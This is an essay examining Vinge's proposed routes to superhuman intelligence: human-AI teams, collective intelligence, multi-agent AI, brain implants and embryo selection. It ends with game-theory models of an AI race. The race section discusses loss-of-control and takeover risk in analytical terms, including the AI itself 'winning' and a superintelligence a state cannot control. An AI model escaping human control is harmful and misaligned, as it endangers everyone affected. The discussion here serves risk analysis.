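Vinge proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost everyone, but he thought few people had studied what a human could do with such a program. He hoped these tournaments would encourage research on amplifying human intelligence, as letting computers compete had encouraged research on AI.

Garry Kasparov tried human-machine teamwork in chess in 1998, when he and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, each using a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had won 4–0 a month earlier when neither had a computer. The computers had removed most of his advantage in calculation.

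In 2005, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, in which players could form teams and use any computers. Several grandmasters entered with computers, but two American amateurs with three ordinary machines won. They were good at choosing which positions to examine and at making their programs analyze them deeply. Kasparov later concluded that a better way of working could let weak players beat strong ones. He also reported that human-machine teams had done better than the strongest machines playing alone, so chess teams passed Vinge's test at that time.

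Human-machine teams probably no longer play chess better than engines alone. Engines are now so strong that a person who overrules one during a game is usually making a mistake. Humans might still contribute in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the international federation allows engines. But nearly all the games in recent correspondence world championship finals have ended in draws. If some people added much to their engines, we would expect them to beat people who added little. The draws could also mean that chess is too simple to reveal the difference, because a slightly better player cannot win if the opponent's moves are already good enough to draw.

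### Decision support and human-AI teams

Decision support systems were popular in the early 1990s, but Vinge thought many were too "oracular". They gave users information but little chance to guide the program. Users can guide modern AI assistants far more, by correcting a draft, adding a fact or asking for another approach. Most experiments have nevertheless studied the kind of arrangement Vinge disliked.

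Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. The researchers measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Combinations did much better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person with AI would outperform about 74 per cent of people without it. But Vinge's test compares the team with its better member, whether human or AI, and on that test the combinations did worse on average:

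| Results included | Team compared with its better member (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Human better than AI when each worked alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than human when each worked alone | −0.54 |
| Tasks that involved choosing between options | −0.27 |
| Tasks that involved creating something | +0.19 |

The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, because it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions probably is not.

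Two tasks from one of the experiments suggest why it matters who is better alone. In both, people saw the AI's prediction before answering:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Someone who accepted every AI verdict on the hotel reviews would have scored 73 per cent, so people's own judgement lowered the team's score by four points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. This weakens the case for amplification as a route to superhuman intelligence, because teams gained where people were still ahead, and there will be fewer such tasks as AI improves.

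Generative AI, which produces text, images and code, has not changed the overall result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which they had used before. Human-AI teams again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than their better member, by 0.35. Only 171 of the results could be used for the comparison with the better member. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

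Some evidence suggests that better-designed teams would do better. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that the typical study gave people one session, no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Teams outperformed their better member by about 0.3 when people received both explanations from the AI and feedback on their answers, but fell short by about the same amount when people received explanations alone. The gain is uncertain because it comes from only 24 results and none of the studies deliberately varied feedback. But it makes sense that people need to see when a machine is wrong before they can learn when to overrule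 it.

These analyses also leave out the cases that would matter most to Vinge. The 2024 analysis included only studies that reported how well the person and the AI each did alone, which excludes tasks that neither could do without the other. If a mathematician and an AI together proved a theorem that neither could prove alone, that would be better evidence for his route than studies of hotel reviews.

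### Groups that work as one organism

Vinge also wanted people to use "groupware", software for working together, to turn a team into a "combination organism". Such software might keep a group focused on its task, make shared records easy to use, and separate members' expertise from their egos. Shared documents, video meetings and tools for writing code together are now common in office work, but it is much less clear whether they make a team smarter than its most capable member.

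Psychologists have tried to find out whether groups have a general intelligence at all. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor typically accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the differences in their scores. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for a similar factor in 699 people who worked in groups of two to five:

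- Forty groups of three spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. One factor accounted for 43 per cent of the differences between groups, and the next for only 18 per cent. Each group then played draughts against a computer, and the main factor predicted how well it did, with a correlation of 0.52.
- In a further 152 groups, the main factor accounted for 44 per cent, and it also predicted performance on an architectural design task.

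The group factor correlated only weakly with members' own intelligence, at 0.15 for the average member and 0.19 for the most intelligent. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and worse if a few people did most of the talking. These findings give some support to Vinge's idea that better rules of order could help a group think better.

Later work has made the evidence for the factor look weaker. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and again found strong support for it. But *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) points out that all 22 studies came from the same team of researchers and only about half had been published. Most of the published studies that the 2021 analysis left out reached different conclusions. In one set of experiments,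 by Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta, members' average IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Two factors fitted the data from Rowe, Hattie and Munro's own 29 student groups better than one, though the sample was small.

Even where the factor exists, it may not predict much. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) found an average correlation of 0.26 between the factor and performance on other group tasks across eight samples. That would account for about 7 per cent of the differences between groups, compared with 27 per cent for the draughts games. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (2025), Kommol, Riedl and Woolley now favour a hierarchy with three factors, for a group's memory, attention and reasoning.

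None of this would show that groups are superhuman. The factor compares groups with one another, as an IQ test compares people, so the top-ranked group could still perform worse than its best member would alone.

### The Internet as a combined tool

Vinge thought the Internet was advancing faster than any of his other proposals and might bring about the Singularity first. He believed the computer systems of 1993 would have collapsed under their own complexity without Usenet, a network of discussion groups where the people who ran those systems helped one another. He compared this combination of people and computers to Margulis's picture of all life on Earth as one data processor, but running a million times faster and with millions of intelligent people as its parts.

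The Internet has since let strangers collaborate on an encyclopedia, original research, and much of the world's software. In 2009, the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to help find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, and within about two months they had one. Nielsen, who had argued with Vinge in 1998, wrote with Gowers about the project. The participants probably found the proof faster than any of them would have alone, but other mathematicians could read and understand it.

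The internet, which Vinge saw as a combined human and machine tool, has also aided the rival route to superhuman intelligence, in which machines may not need humans. AI companies train their models on enormous amounts of text, much of which people posted online for one another.

### Whether firms and markets are already superhuman

In his 1998 message, Vinge said he had come to find the "Metaman" scenario much more plausible, and expected it to involve a very gentle takeoff. The name comes from a 1993 book by the biophysicist Gregory Stock, who argued that people and their machines were merging into a single global organism. Vinge recalled that at an AI conference in 1982, around the time he began using the term "Singularity", an audience member had objected that this version of it happened centuries ago.

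Sullivan defended much the same view in the 1998 debate. He compared the market to an ocean of minds that exchange thoughts and wishes through language, writing and prices. He said a huge structure had once formed in it to send people to the Moon, and broke up when nobody would keep paying for it. He had heard that no single person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or even Microsoft Excel. The head of a company, he argued, has only a human mind but bases decisions on more prior work than any human could do. He concluded that, as far as superhuman beings and achievements were concerned, the Singularity had already happened.

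Sullivan was right about scale. An aircraft manufacturer knows more than any engineer, does more work in a day than an engineer could in a lifetime, and can last a century. But as he admitted, it can also be very stupid if its head is a fool or receives false data.

Perhaps nobody understands the whole of a 747, but someone presumably had the idea for each part and could explain it to a colleague. So aircraft are not the kind of advance that the weak opacity claim is about. In quality of thought, a firm is closer to Vinge's weak superhumanity, with many people in place of a single fast mind.

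Markets are a harder case, because they can use knowledge that no one person has. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of a tin shortage. The price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it. Together they solve a problem that none of them has stated. But economists can explain how this happens, and a market cannot write a proof or design an engine unless someone in it can.

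In 1999, Kasparov played a chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves over the Internet with advice from several strong young players. Most of the voters could never have played so well alone. Kasparov had to work extremely hard for four months, but he won. One game proves little, but it shows that a group can play far better than its typical member without surpassing the best human.

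Vinge wrote in 1996 that the idea of corporations as living creatures was for the moment "a whimsy or a legal contrivance", but he expected it to become practical when networks included computers of superhuman power. On that view, firms show how a superhuman mind might be organised but still lack the computers needed to form one.

### Groups of AI agents

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, could be those parts. In 1998, Vinge was already impressed by systems made of many small cooperating programs, and rated them the most likely source of a Singularity. Developers now often give a large task to a group of agents. One might divide up the work, several others might do it, and another might check the results.

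Whether grouping AI agents helps depends a good deal on the task. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a lead agent with several helpers did far better than a single agent on its internal test of research questions. But the group also processed much more text, and on a related public test, the amount of text processed explained most of the differences in performance. Much of the group's advantage may therefore have come from doing more work, as with Sullivan's firms. Later that year, researchers at Google and MIT found that groups did much better than single agents on financial analysis, which they could divide into separate parts, but worse on planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before.

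Some simple arithmetic shows when a group could think better than its members, as well as do more. Suppose five agents answer a question, and their mistakes are independent of one another:

| Chance that each agent is right | Chance that most of the five are right | Chance that at least one is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 99.8% |
| 40% | 32% | 92% |

Voting makes a group more accurate on questions that each agent would usually get right, but less accurate on those each would usually get wrong. To be superhuman, a group would have to answer the second kind correctly. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so real groups will gain less from voting than the table implies.

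The last column is more encouraging, but it applies only if the group can recognise a correct answer once a member finds it. Agents working on a formal proof can do this, because a program can check each attempt. A group deciding whether a new law will work well in twenty years has no comparable check, and adding more agents may only make them agree more confidently on a mistake.

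## Brain interfaces and biological enhancement as routes to superhuman intelligence

Two of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence would change the brain itself, one by connecting it directly to a computer and the other by improving it biologically. Both would go further than software, which can make a team cleverer without changing anybody's brain.

### Vinge's figures for brain links

By 1993, engineers could build devices that passed signals from a nerve to a silicon chip. Vinge regarded artificial limbs that used these devices as an exciting step towards direct communication with the brain. He thought a slow link into the brain itself might also work, because people learn so flexibly that surgeons might not have to pick exactly the right neurons. Even 100 bits a second, he wrote, would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only choose items from a menu.

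Vinge considered tapping the optic nerve for a fast link and thought it might carry about 1 megabit a second. *The restless brain* gives the same figure for the information leaving the retina, while Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the nerve's capacity at 100 megabits a second or less. Surgeons would have to know the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. Adding a fast link to the brain's existing pathways, instead of taking one over, would be much harder still, and Vinge wrote that just sticking a grid of receivers into a brain "certainly won't do it".

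He suggested that the grid might work if it were in place while the brain formed in the embryo, so that the brain could grow up using it, and he proposed trying this on animals. He expected no amplification of intelligence in the first years, but thought the work might eventually produce animals with extra senses and "interesting intellectual abilities".

### What implants can do now

Casey Harrell, who has the paralysing disease ALS, uses an implant that records his brain signals when he tries to speak, and a computer turns them into words. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues report in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain-computer interface for speech and cursor control* (2026) that he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, without researchers' help. In that time he communicated more than 1.9 million words, averaging about 56 a minute, according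 to *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026).

The table compares his speed with other recent systems and with people who have no implant. The last column assumes five characters to a word and one bit to a character, as Zheng and Meister do:

| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant that decodes attempted finger movements on a keyboard | 22 | 1.8 |
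| Neuralink's typing system (the company's claim) | 40 | 3.3 |
| Implant that produces a voice as the user tries to speak, 1,024-word vocabulary | 47.5 | 4.0 |
| Harrell's implant | 56 | 4.7 |
| Skilled typist | 120 | 10 |
| Comfortable narration | 160 | 13 |

The figure for finger movements comes from Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, and the one for the voice implant from *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026). The voice implant also reached 90.9 words a minute, but only when its user chose from 50 set phrases. Each choice conveys at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, however many words the phrase contains.

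All these systems restore an ability that illness or injury has taken away, and none lets a person communicate faster than healthy people do. Cursor control comes closest to an exception. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports Neuralink's claim that several of its users have exceeded the 8 to 10 bits a second typical of an able-bodied person with a mouse. If the claim is right, people with implants can control a cursor slightly better than people using a mouse, which is still far from superhuman intelligence.

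Harrell can talk with his family and work even though his link carries less than 5 bits a second, about a twentieth of the rate Vinge had in mind. But this is only one person's experience, and the system is not yet consistently accurate in natural conversation (Nature Asia, 2026).

### The estimate of ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister think faster brain-computer links would give healthy people very little, because human thought and behaviour run at only about 10 bits a second. They calculate this rate from how many different things a person could do in the next second, ignoring variations that do not matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key.

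English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. For a skilled typist, therefore,

2 words a second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits a second.

Something other than slow fingers could be the cause, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks in which people take in information before they move. In 2023, Tommy Cherry inspected a scrambled Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds, put on a blindfold and solved it. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, at 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards took in about 18 bits a second, and one who memorised binary digits for five minutes took in about 5.

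The senses are vastly faster. The light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, so the brain discards nearly everything it receives. Zheng and Meister cannot fully explain this gap. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person, so a shortage of neurons doesn't obviously explain it. They point out that conscious thought seems to handle one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another.

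If people are limited by how fast they think, a faster link between brain and computer soon stops helping. The New York Times (2024) cites a study in which 168,000 volunteers typed 51 words a minute on average, or about 4 bits a second. If an average typist can form sentences as fast as a narrator speaks them, a perfect implant would let her write about three times faster. Dictation software could already give her much the same speed. A link a thousand times faster than that would add nothing, because she could not form sentences any faster.

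Elon Musk founded Neuralink partly to escape such limits. He said that communicating with fingers is too slow, and that the company's long-term purpose was a connection fast enough for people to live in symbiosis with AI. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with the computer at about 10 bits a second, and that a telephone would work just as well.

### Objections to the estimate

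The figure of 10 bits a second depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) reports that speech carries about 39 bits a second if we count sounds and about 13 if we count words. Zheng and Meister's own list includes 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the figure of 10 contested. Even a limit of 50 would be 20,000 times lower than the rate Vinge hoped to get from the optic nerve. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle also accepts a bottleneck below 50, though he has reason to want a higher limit because his company, Paradromics, makes implants.

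Paradromics says its device transmitted more than 200 bits a second in preclinical tests. This is evidence of the hardware's capacity, not of how much information a person would produce to send through it.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in the *Times* that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a stumble. Including them would give a much higher rate, and a faster link might well help someone control a robotic body more gracefully. But for conscious tasks, he thought the argument was "pretty airtight".

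A more serious gap is that every measurement comes from people using an ordinary body to do a set task, which leaves out thinking that is not expressed in action. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, therefore leaves open whether the brain contains a faster stream of plans or meanings that an implant might tap, but doubts that it would be faster by several orders of magnitude. Brains evolved to control muscles, whose speed is fairly fixed, and the electrical rhythms of mammals' brains have kept much the same timing even as brain volume has grown several thousandfold.

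Jiang also points out that reading more from a person's brain does not necessarily let that person say more. An implant might detect a word the person considered and rejected, or an emotion they would rather keep private. If the system sends these out without asking, its output is no longer what the person chose to say, and if they must approve each one, they can communicate only as fast as they can approve. Putting skills into a brain would be difficult for another reason, because a pattern copied from a pianist's brain would have to fit the recipient's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes. A faster link might therefore shorten practice without replacing it.

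Some of these objections do not apply to Vinge's idea of a grid in the embryo. A brain that grew up with a second output channel might organise itself differently, so measurements of ordinary adults are weak evidence about it. But for the idea to work, such a brain would still have to overcome whatever limits conscious thought to one thing at a time, and the cause of that limit is unknown.

Bits per second also don't measure the quality of what a person says. Einstein could state in a few seconds an equation that had taken him years to reach. A person could become far more intelligent while still speaking at 13 bits per second, if what they said was better. The slow rate of speech therefore doesn't rule out the biological route, which aims to improve the thinking itself.

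### Choosing among embryos

The most practical form of biological enhancement so far is embryo selection. It works like this:

1. A couple produces several embryos through in vitro fertilisation.
2. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo and reads its DNA.
3. A computer adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict each embryo's IQ.
4. The doctor transfers the embryo with the highest score.

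If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

gain = *s* × *m*(*n*),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the predicted scores among the sibling embryos and *m*(*n*) is the expected highest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten embryos, *m* is about 1.54.

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Bostrom took *s* to be 7.5 IQ points, which gives 7.5 × 1.54 ≈ 11.5 points. This is an upper estimate, because it requires a predictor much better than any that exists. About half of the inherited variation that such scores capture lies between siblings, and IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so a score that explains a fraction *r*² of the differences in IQ gives *s* = 15 × √(*r*²/2):

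| Share of IQ differences explained | *s* | Gain from ten embryos |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 11.5 points |
| 10% | 3.4 | 5.2 points |
| 4% | 2.1 | 3.3 points |

Using the predictors of their time, Ehud Karavani and colleagues expected a gain of only about 2.5 IQ points in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019). Going from ten embryos to a hundred raises *m*, the expected score of the top embryo in standard deviations above the mean, only from 1.54 to 2.51, and few couples can produce close to a hundred.

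Companies have been more optimistic. In October 2024, the *Guardian* reported that the American firm Heliospect Genomics had told prospective customers that embryo selection could add more than six IQ points, and that it charged up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos. By the formula above, a gain of six points would require a score that explains about 14 per cent of the differences in IQ when choosing from ten embryos, or 5 per cent when choosing from 100.

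Scores also tend to predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, partly because parents who pass on favourable variants often also provide a favourable home. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised in 2023 that this kind of embryo testing was not yet appropriate for clinical use.

Even a gain of 11.5 points would only move an average child past about 78 per cent of the population, and would not make anyone superhuman. It would have a larger effect on the number of exceptional people. If IQs follow a normal distribution, about one person in 32,000 scores above 160. That would rise to about one in 16,000 if everyone gained 2.5 points, and about one in 1,600 if everyone gained 11.5.

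The route is also slow. A child from an embryo chosen in late 2026 would turn 25 in 2052, and parents could repeat the selection only once a generation. Shulman and Bostrom discussed speeding this up by growing eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells and running several rounds of selection in the laboratory. Nobody has yet had a child this way, and children born after the last round would still have to grow up.

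### The case for enhancing people first

Some people think it would be worth waiting for human enhancement. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, and call for a worldwide halt. Both favour making people more intelligent as a possible way forward. They hope that much more intelligent people could work out how to build safe machines, or recognise that a plausible plan would fail. Such people would also start with human motives, whereas nobody yet knows how to give a machine motives we could rely on.

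The argument is strongest if safety research lacks insight more than time or money. But smarter people might also build dangerous machines sooner, and they might not choose to work on safety. The halt would also have to last for decades, or the machines would arrive before the enhanced children had finished school. Zheng and Meister expect machines to think at kilobits a second and compare people among them to snails on a highway. Enhanced people would be just as slow by comparison if they still thought at 10 bits a second.

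Human motives have drawbacks as well as benefits, which is why Vinge feared a "rather sinister elite", a worry he credited to one of his informal reviewers. At $50,000 a time, embryo selection would benefit rich families first. A lead of three points would hardly let them dominate anyone, but several generations of selection, or an implant that worked well, might. Yet Vinge observed that losers in the modern world often adopt the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. If enhancement became as cheap and widespread as vaccination, the elite might not last long.

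### Whether enhanced people would see further

If the limit on prediction depends on the observer, people who became more intelligent could predict further ahead. If enhancement came in small steps, ordinary people could still understand their predictions. A child with 11 extra IQ points would grow up in an ordinary family, speak its language and want many of the same things. She could foresee a little more than her parents and explain it to them, and her own children could do the same for her.

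This relay would help only people alive at the time, and only while each generation could tell the previous one most of what mattered. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed 10 bits a second, day and night, for a hundred years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. If an implant, or a brain that had grown up with one, could absorb 1,000 bits a second, someone with it would learn as much in a year as the other person had in a century. But she could pass it on to unenhanced friends only at the speed of speech, so she would have to summarise. Her friends might learn which way things were going and whether to worry, but they would have to take most of her reasons on trust.

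## Whether competition makes superhuman intelligence unavoidable

Waiting for enhanced people to make machines safe would work only if everyone who could build the machines agreed to wait. Vinge thought they never would. In 1993 he wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it".

His reason was competition. Every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that bans such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Progress toward a superhuman mind can continue without anyone deciding to build one. A bank buys a slightly better program for detecting fraud, an army buys one for reading satellite photographs, and the sales pay for research into the next version. A government that wanted to stop the process would have to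 decide at what point to ban further improvements to useful programs.

Vinge's argument assumes that whoever builds a superhuman intelligence will gain from it, and that people who would rather stop cannot trust one another to do so. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how much his conclusion depends on these assumptions.

### When racing pays

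*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) compares several games in which two players each decide whether to build something powerful. In the simplest, a player gives up 1 unit to build, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10. The lone builder gains 9 and the other player loses 10. If both build, each loses 1, and if neither does, nothing changes. Each player does better by building, whether the other doesn't build (9 rather than 0) or does (−1 rather than −10). So both build and lose 1 each, although both would have preferred that neither build. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation Vinge had in mind.

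The situation changes if the winner might lose control of what it has built. In a traditional arms race one side can pull ahead and win, but Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, argued that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. Suppose that if anyone builds, there is some chance of a disaster that costs both players everything they own, which is 10 units each:

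| Chance of disaster | You build alone | Both build | Only the other builds | Neither builds | Your best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | −1 | −10 | 0 | Build |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | 0 | Do what the other does |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 | Hold back |

If the chance of disaster is *p*, the expected payoff is 9 − 20*p* for a lone builder and −1 − 10*p* for each of two builders. Building is better whatever the other player does if *p* is below 45 per cent, and holding back is better whatever the other player does if *p* is above 90 per cent. Between these figures, each player does best by matching the other, so mutual restraint and a race are both stable.

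Grace made up the payoffs, and pointed out that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building an AI. If a disaster took 100 units from each player instead of 10, a player would no longer gain by building alone once the risk reached about 8 per cent. She reported that in surveys, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 per cent. On those figures, it is unclear whether the players are in a prisoner's dilemma.

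### How much trust restraint requires

In the middle game, each player has to estimate how likely the other is to cheat. Suppose the risk of disaster is 50 per cent, and the other player will secretly build with probability *q*. Holding back has an expected payoff of −10*q*, and building has one of −1 − 5*q*. Holding back is better if *q* is below 20 per cent, so a player needs to be at least 80 per cent confident that the other will keep the agreement. If the risk of disaster is 70 per cent, 29 per cent confidence is enough. Inspections therefore don't have to be perfect, and they can be less reliable when the technology is more dangerous.

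Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that states racing to build superintelligence face a trust dilemma. They started from the racers' own assumption that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival would have a strong reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. Losing control of a machine that could defeat any army would be fatal to the country that built it, and the few people who did control it could overthrow their own government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war.

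One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples shows how a country might still choose to race. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as extinction, it will build, because that is the smaller risk. To change that decision, an agreement would have to bring the chance of China building one below 10 per cent.

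Inspectors have to confirm that a country is complying without learning its military secrets. This is easiest when a technology's military and civilian uses look different and the technology has not spread through the economy. Katzke and Futerman thought AI in general met neither condition but a superintelligence project would meet both, since it would need the very largest data centres. They admitted that this could change if developers learned to train such a system on less hardware or across many sites. They also did not solve the problem of small steps, which makes Vinge's argument hard to answer. Companies develop their most capable models as commercial products, so an inspector might have to distinguish the last permitted model from the first forbidden one.

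### How a race reduces precautions

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which everybody builds and each team decides only how careful to be:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1.
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI.
- That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
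- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and it values winning instead of a rival at *s* × *e*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

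*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. The table gives the risk of disaster when *μ* is 2, which means that the most capable team could take every precaution and still score higher than a team of less than half its capability that took none:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
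| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race to superintelligence becomes more dangerous with more rivals, more enmity, and more knowledge of where each team stands. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to skip precautions. In his 1998 replies, Vinge imagined a race between two countries, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win permanently. They spy on each other with better and better technology until, in the final hours, both take very big risks. He thought this "might be a real extinction event".

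The model can't show that a race is unavoidable, because Armstrong and colleagues gave their teams no option to stop. They also assumed that one team's precautions do nothing to make another team's AI safer. Grace tried a model in which a player's safety work helps a reckless rival half as much as it helps the player. In one example, the cautious player had no chance of winning if it worked only on safety, and a 50 per cent chance if it did no safety work. Unsafe AI had a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future, and the rival was somewhat more likely to misuse a success. The cautious player still did best by working only on safety, because a fairly safe victory for the rival was better than an unsafe victory of its own. This result depends on the rival using the cautious player's safety research.

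### When a state would pause in its own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, added the option to pause. Two states compete, and each can race, with a 15 per cent chance of disaster if it wins, or pause to make its work fully safe. A state that pauses can still win, but its chances are worse if the other races. The benefit of winning safely is 1. If the other state is pausing, a state does best to pause too when the cost of disaster is at least

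*C* = *W* × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) × *L* / 0.15 − 1,

where *W* is the winner's advantage over the loser, *L* is the state's chance of losing if both pause and *B* measures how much racing helps. If the winner takes everything, *W* is 1. Two equal states each have *L* = 0.5, and when the better-prepared state can be fairly sure of winning, *B* is 1.5. The threshold is then about 1.6, so mutual restraint is stable if a disaster would be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. A state would pause even against a racing rival only if the figure were about 8.9. If losing the race were less terrible, with *W* at 0.7, the first threshold would fall to about 0.8.

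Vinge's "someone else" appears when the states are unequal. Suppose one has a 90 per cent chance of winning if both pause. Once the harm from a disaster reaches about 1, this state will pause even if the other races, because it would probably still win. But the weaker state will race until the harm reaches about 3.7. Between these figures, the stronger state pauses while the weaker one tries to overtake it.

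Human extinction would presumably be far more than 3.7 times as bad as victory would be good, but the result depends on what governments believe. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public are taking the danger more seriously. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that employs two of the seven authors, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. In the institute's polling, 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at Bletchley Park in 2023, and eleven countries and the European Union agreed in 2024 to set up a network of AI safety institutes.

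Other evidence points towards a race. Roussel and colleagues count President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety among the signs of growing concern, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. A US congressional commission had recommended in 2024 that the country race to human-level AI with a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 2025, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited his plan as evidence that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is Vinge's argument again, and it is a good one against stopping alone, but it doesn't show that China would refuse to stop if the United States did.

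### Technologies that people have held back

Grace thinks people greatly overestimate how hard it is to resist a valuable technology. She lists nuclear power, geoengineering and human cloning among the technologies that people have slowed because of worries about safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease kills about 500,000 people a year. People can also be slow to develop useful inventions that nobody opposes. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

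Editing the genes of human embryos is one of her best examples, because countries with very different cultures rejected it without a treaty, even though it might have made them more competitive. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. His case shows that one determined person can break a norm, but no government responded by starting a race. Countries gave up relatively little by holding back, however, because any that hoped to gain cleverer citizens this way would have had to wait decades for them to grow up, whereas a better AI model can earn money within weeks.

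Biological weapons give Vinge more support. The United States gave them up in 1969, and a 1972 treaty banned them but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from one of its military plants and killed more than 60 people. The ban had ensured that somebody else got ahead, as Vinge argues bans do. But the Soviet Union gained no decisive advantage from cheating, because germs are hard to control and its rivals had nuclear weapons. The United States did not return to making biological weapons even after it learned about the Soviet programme.

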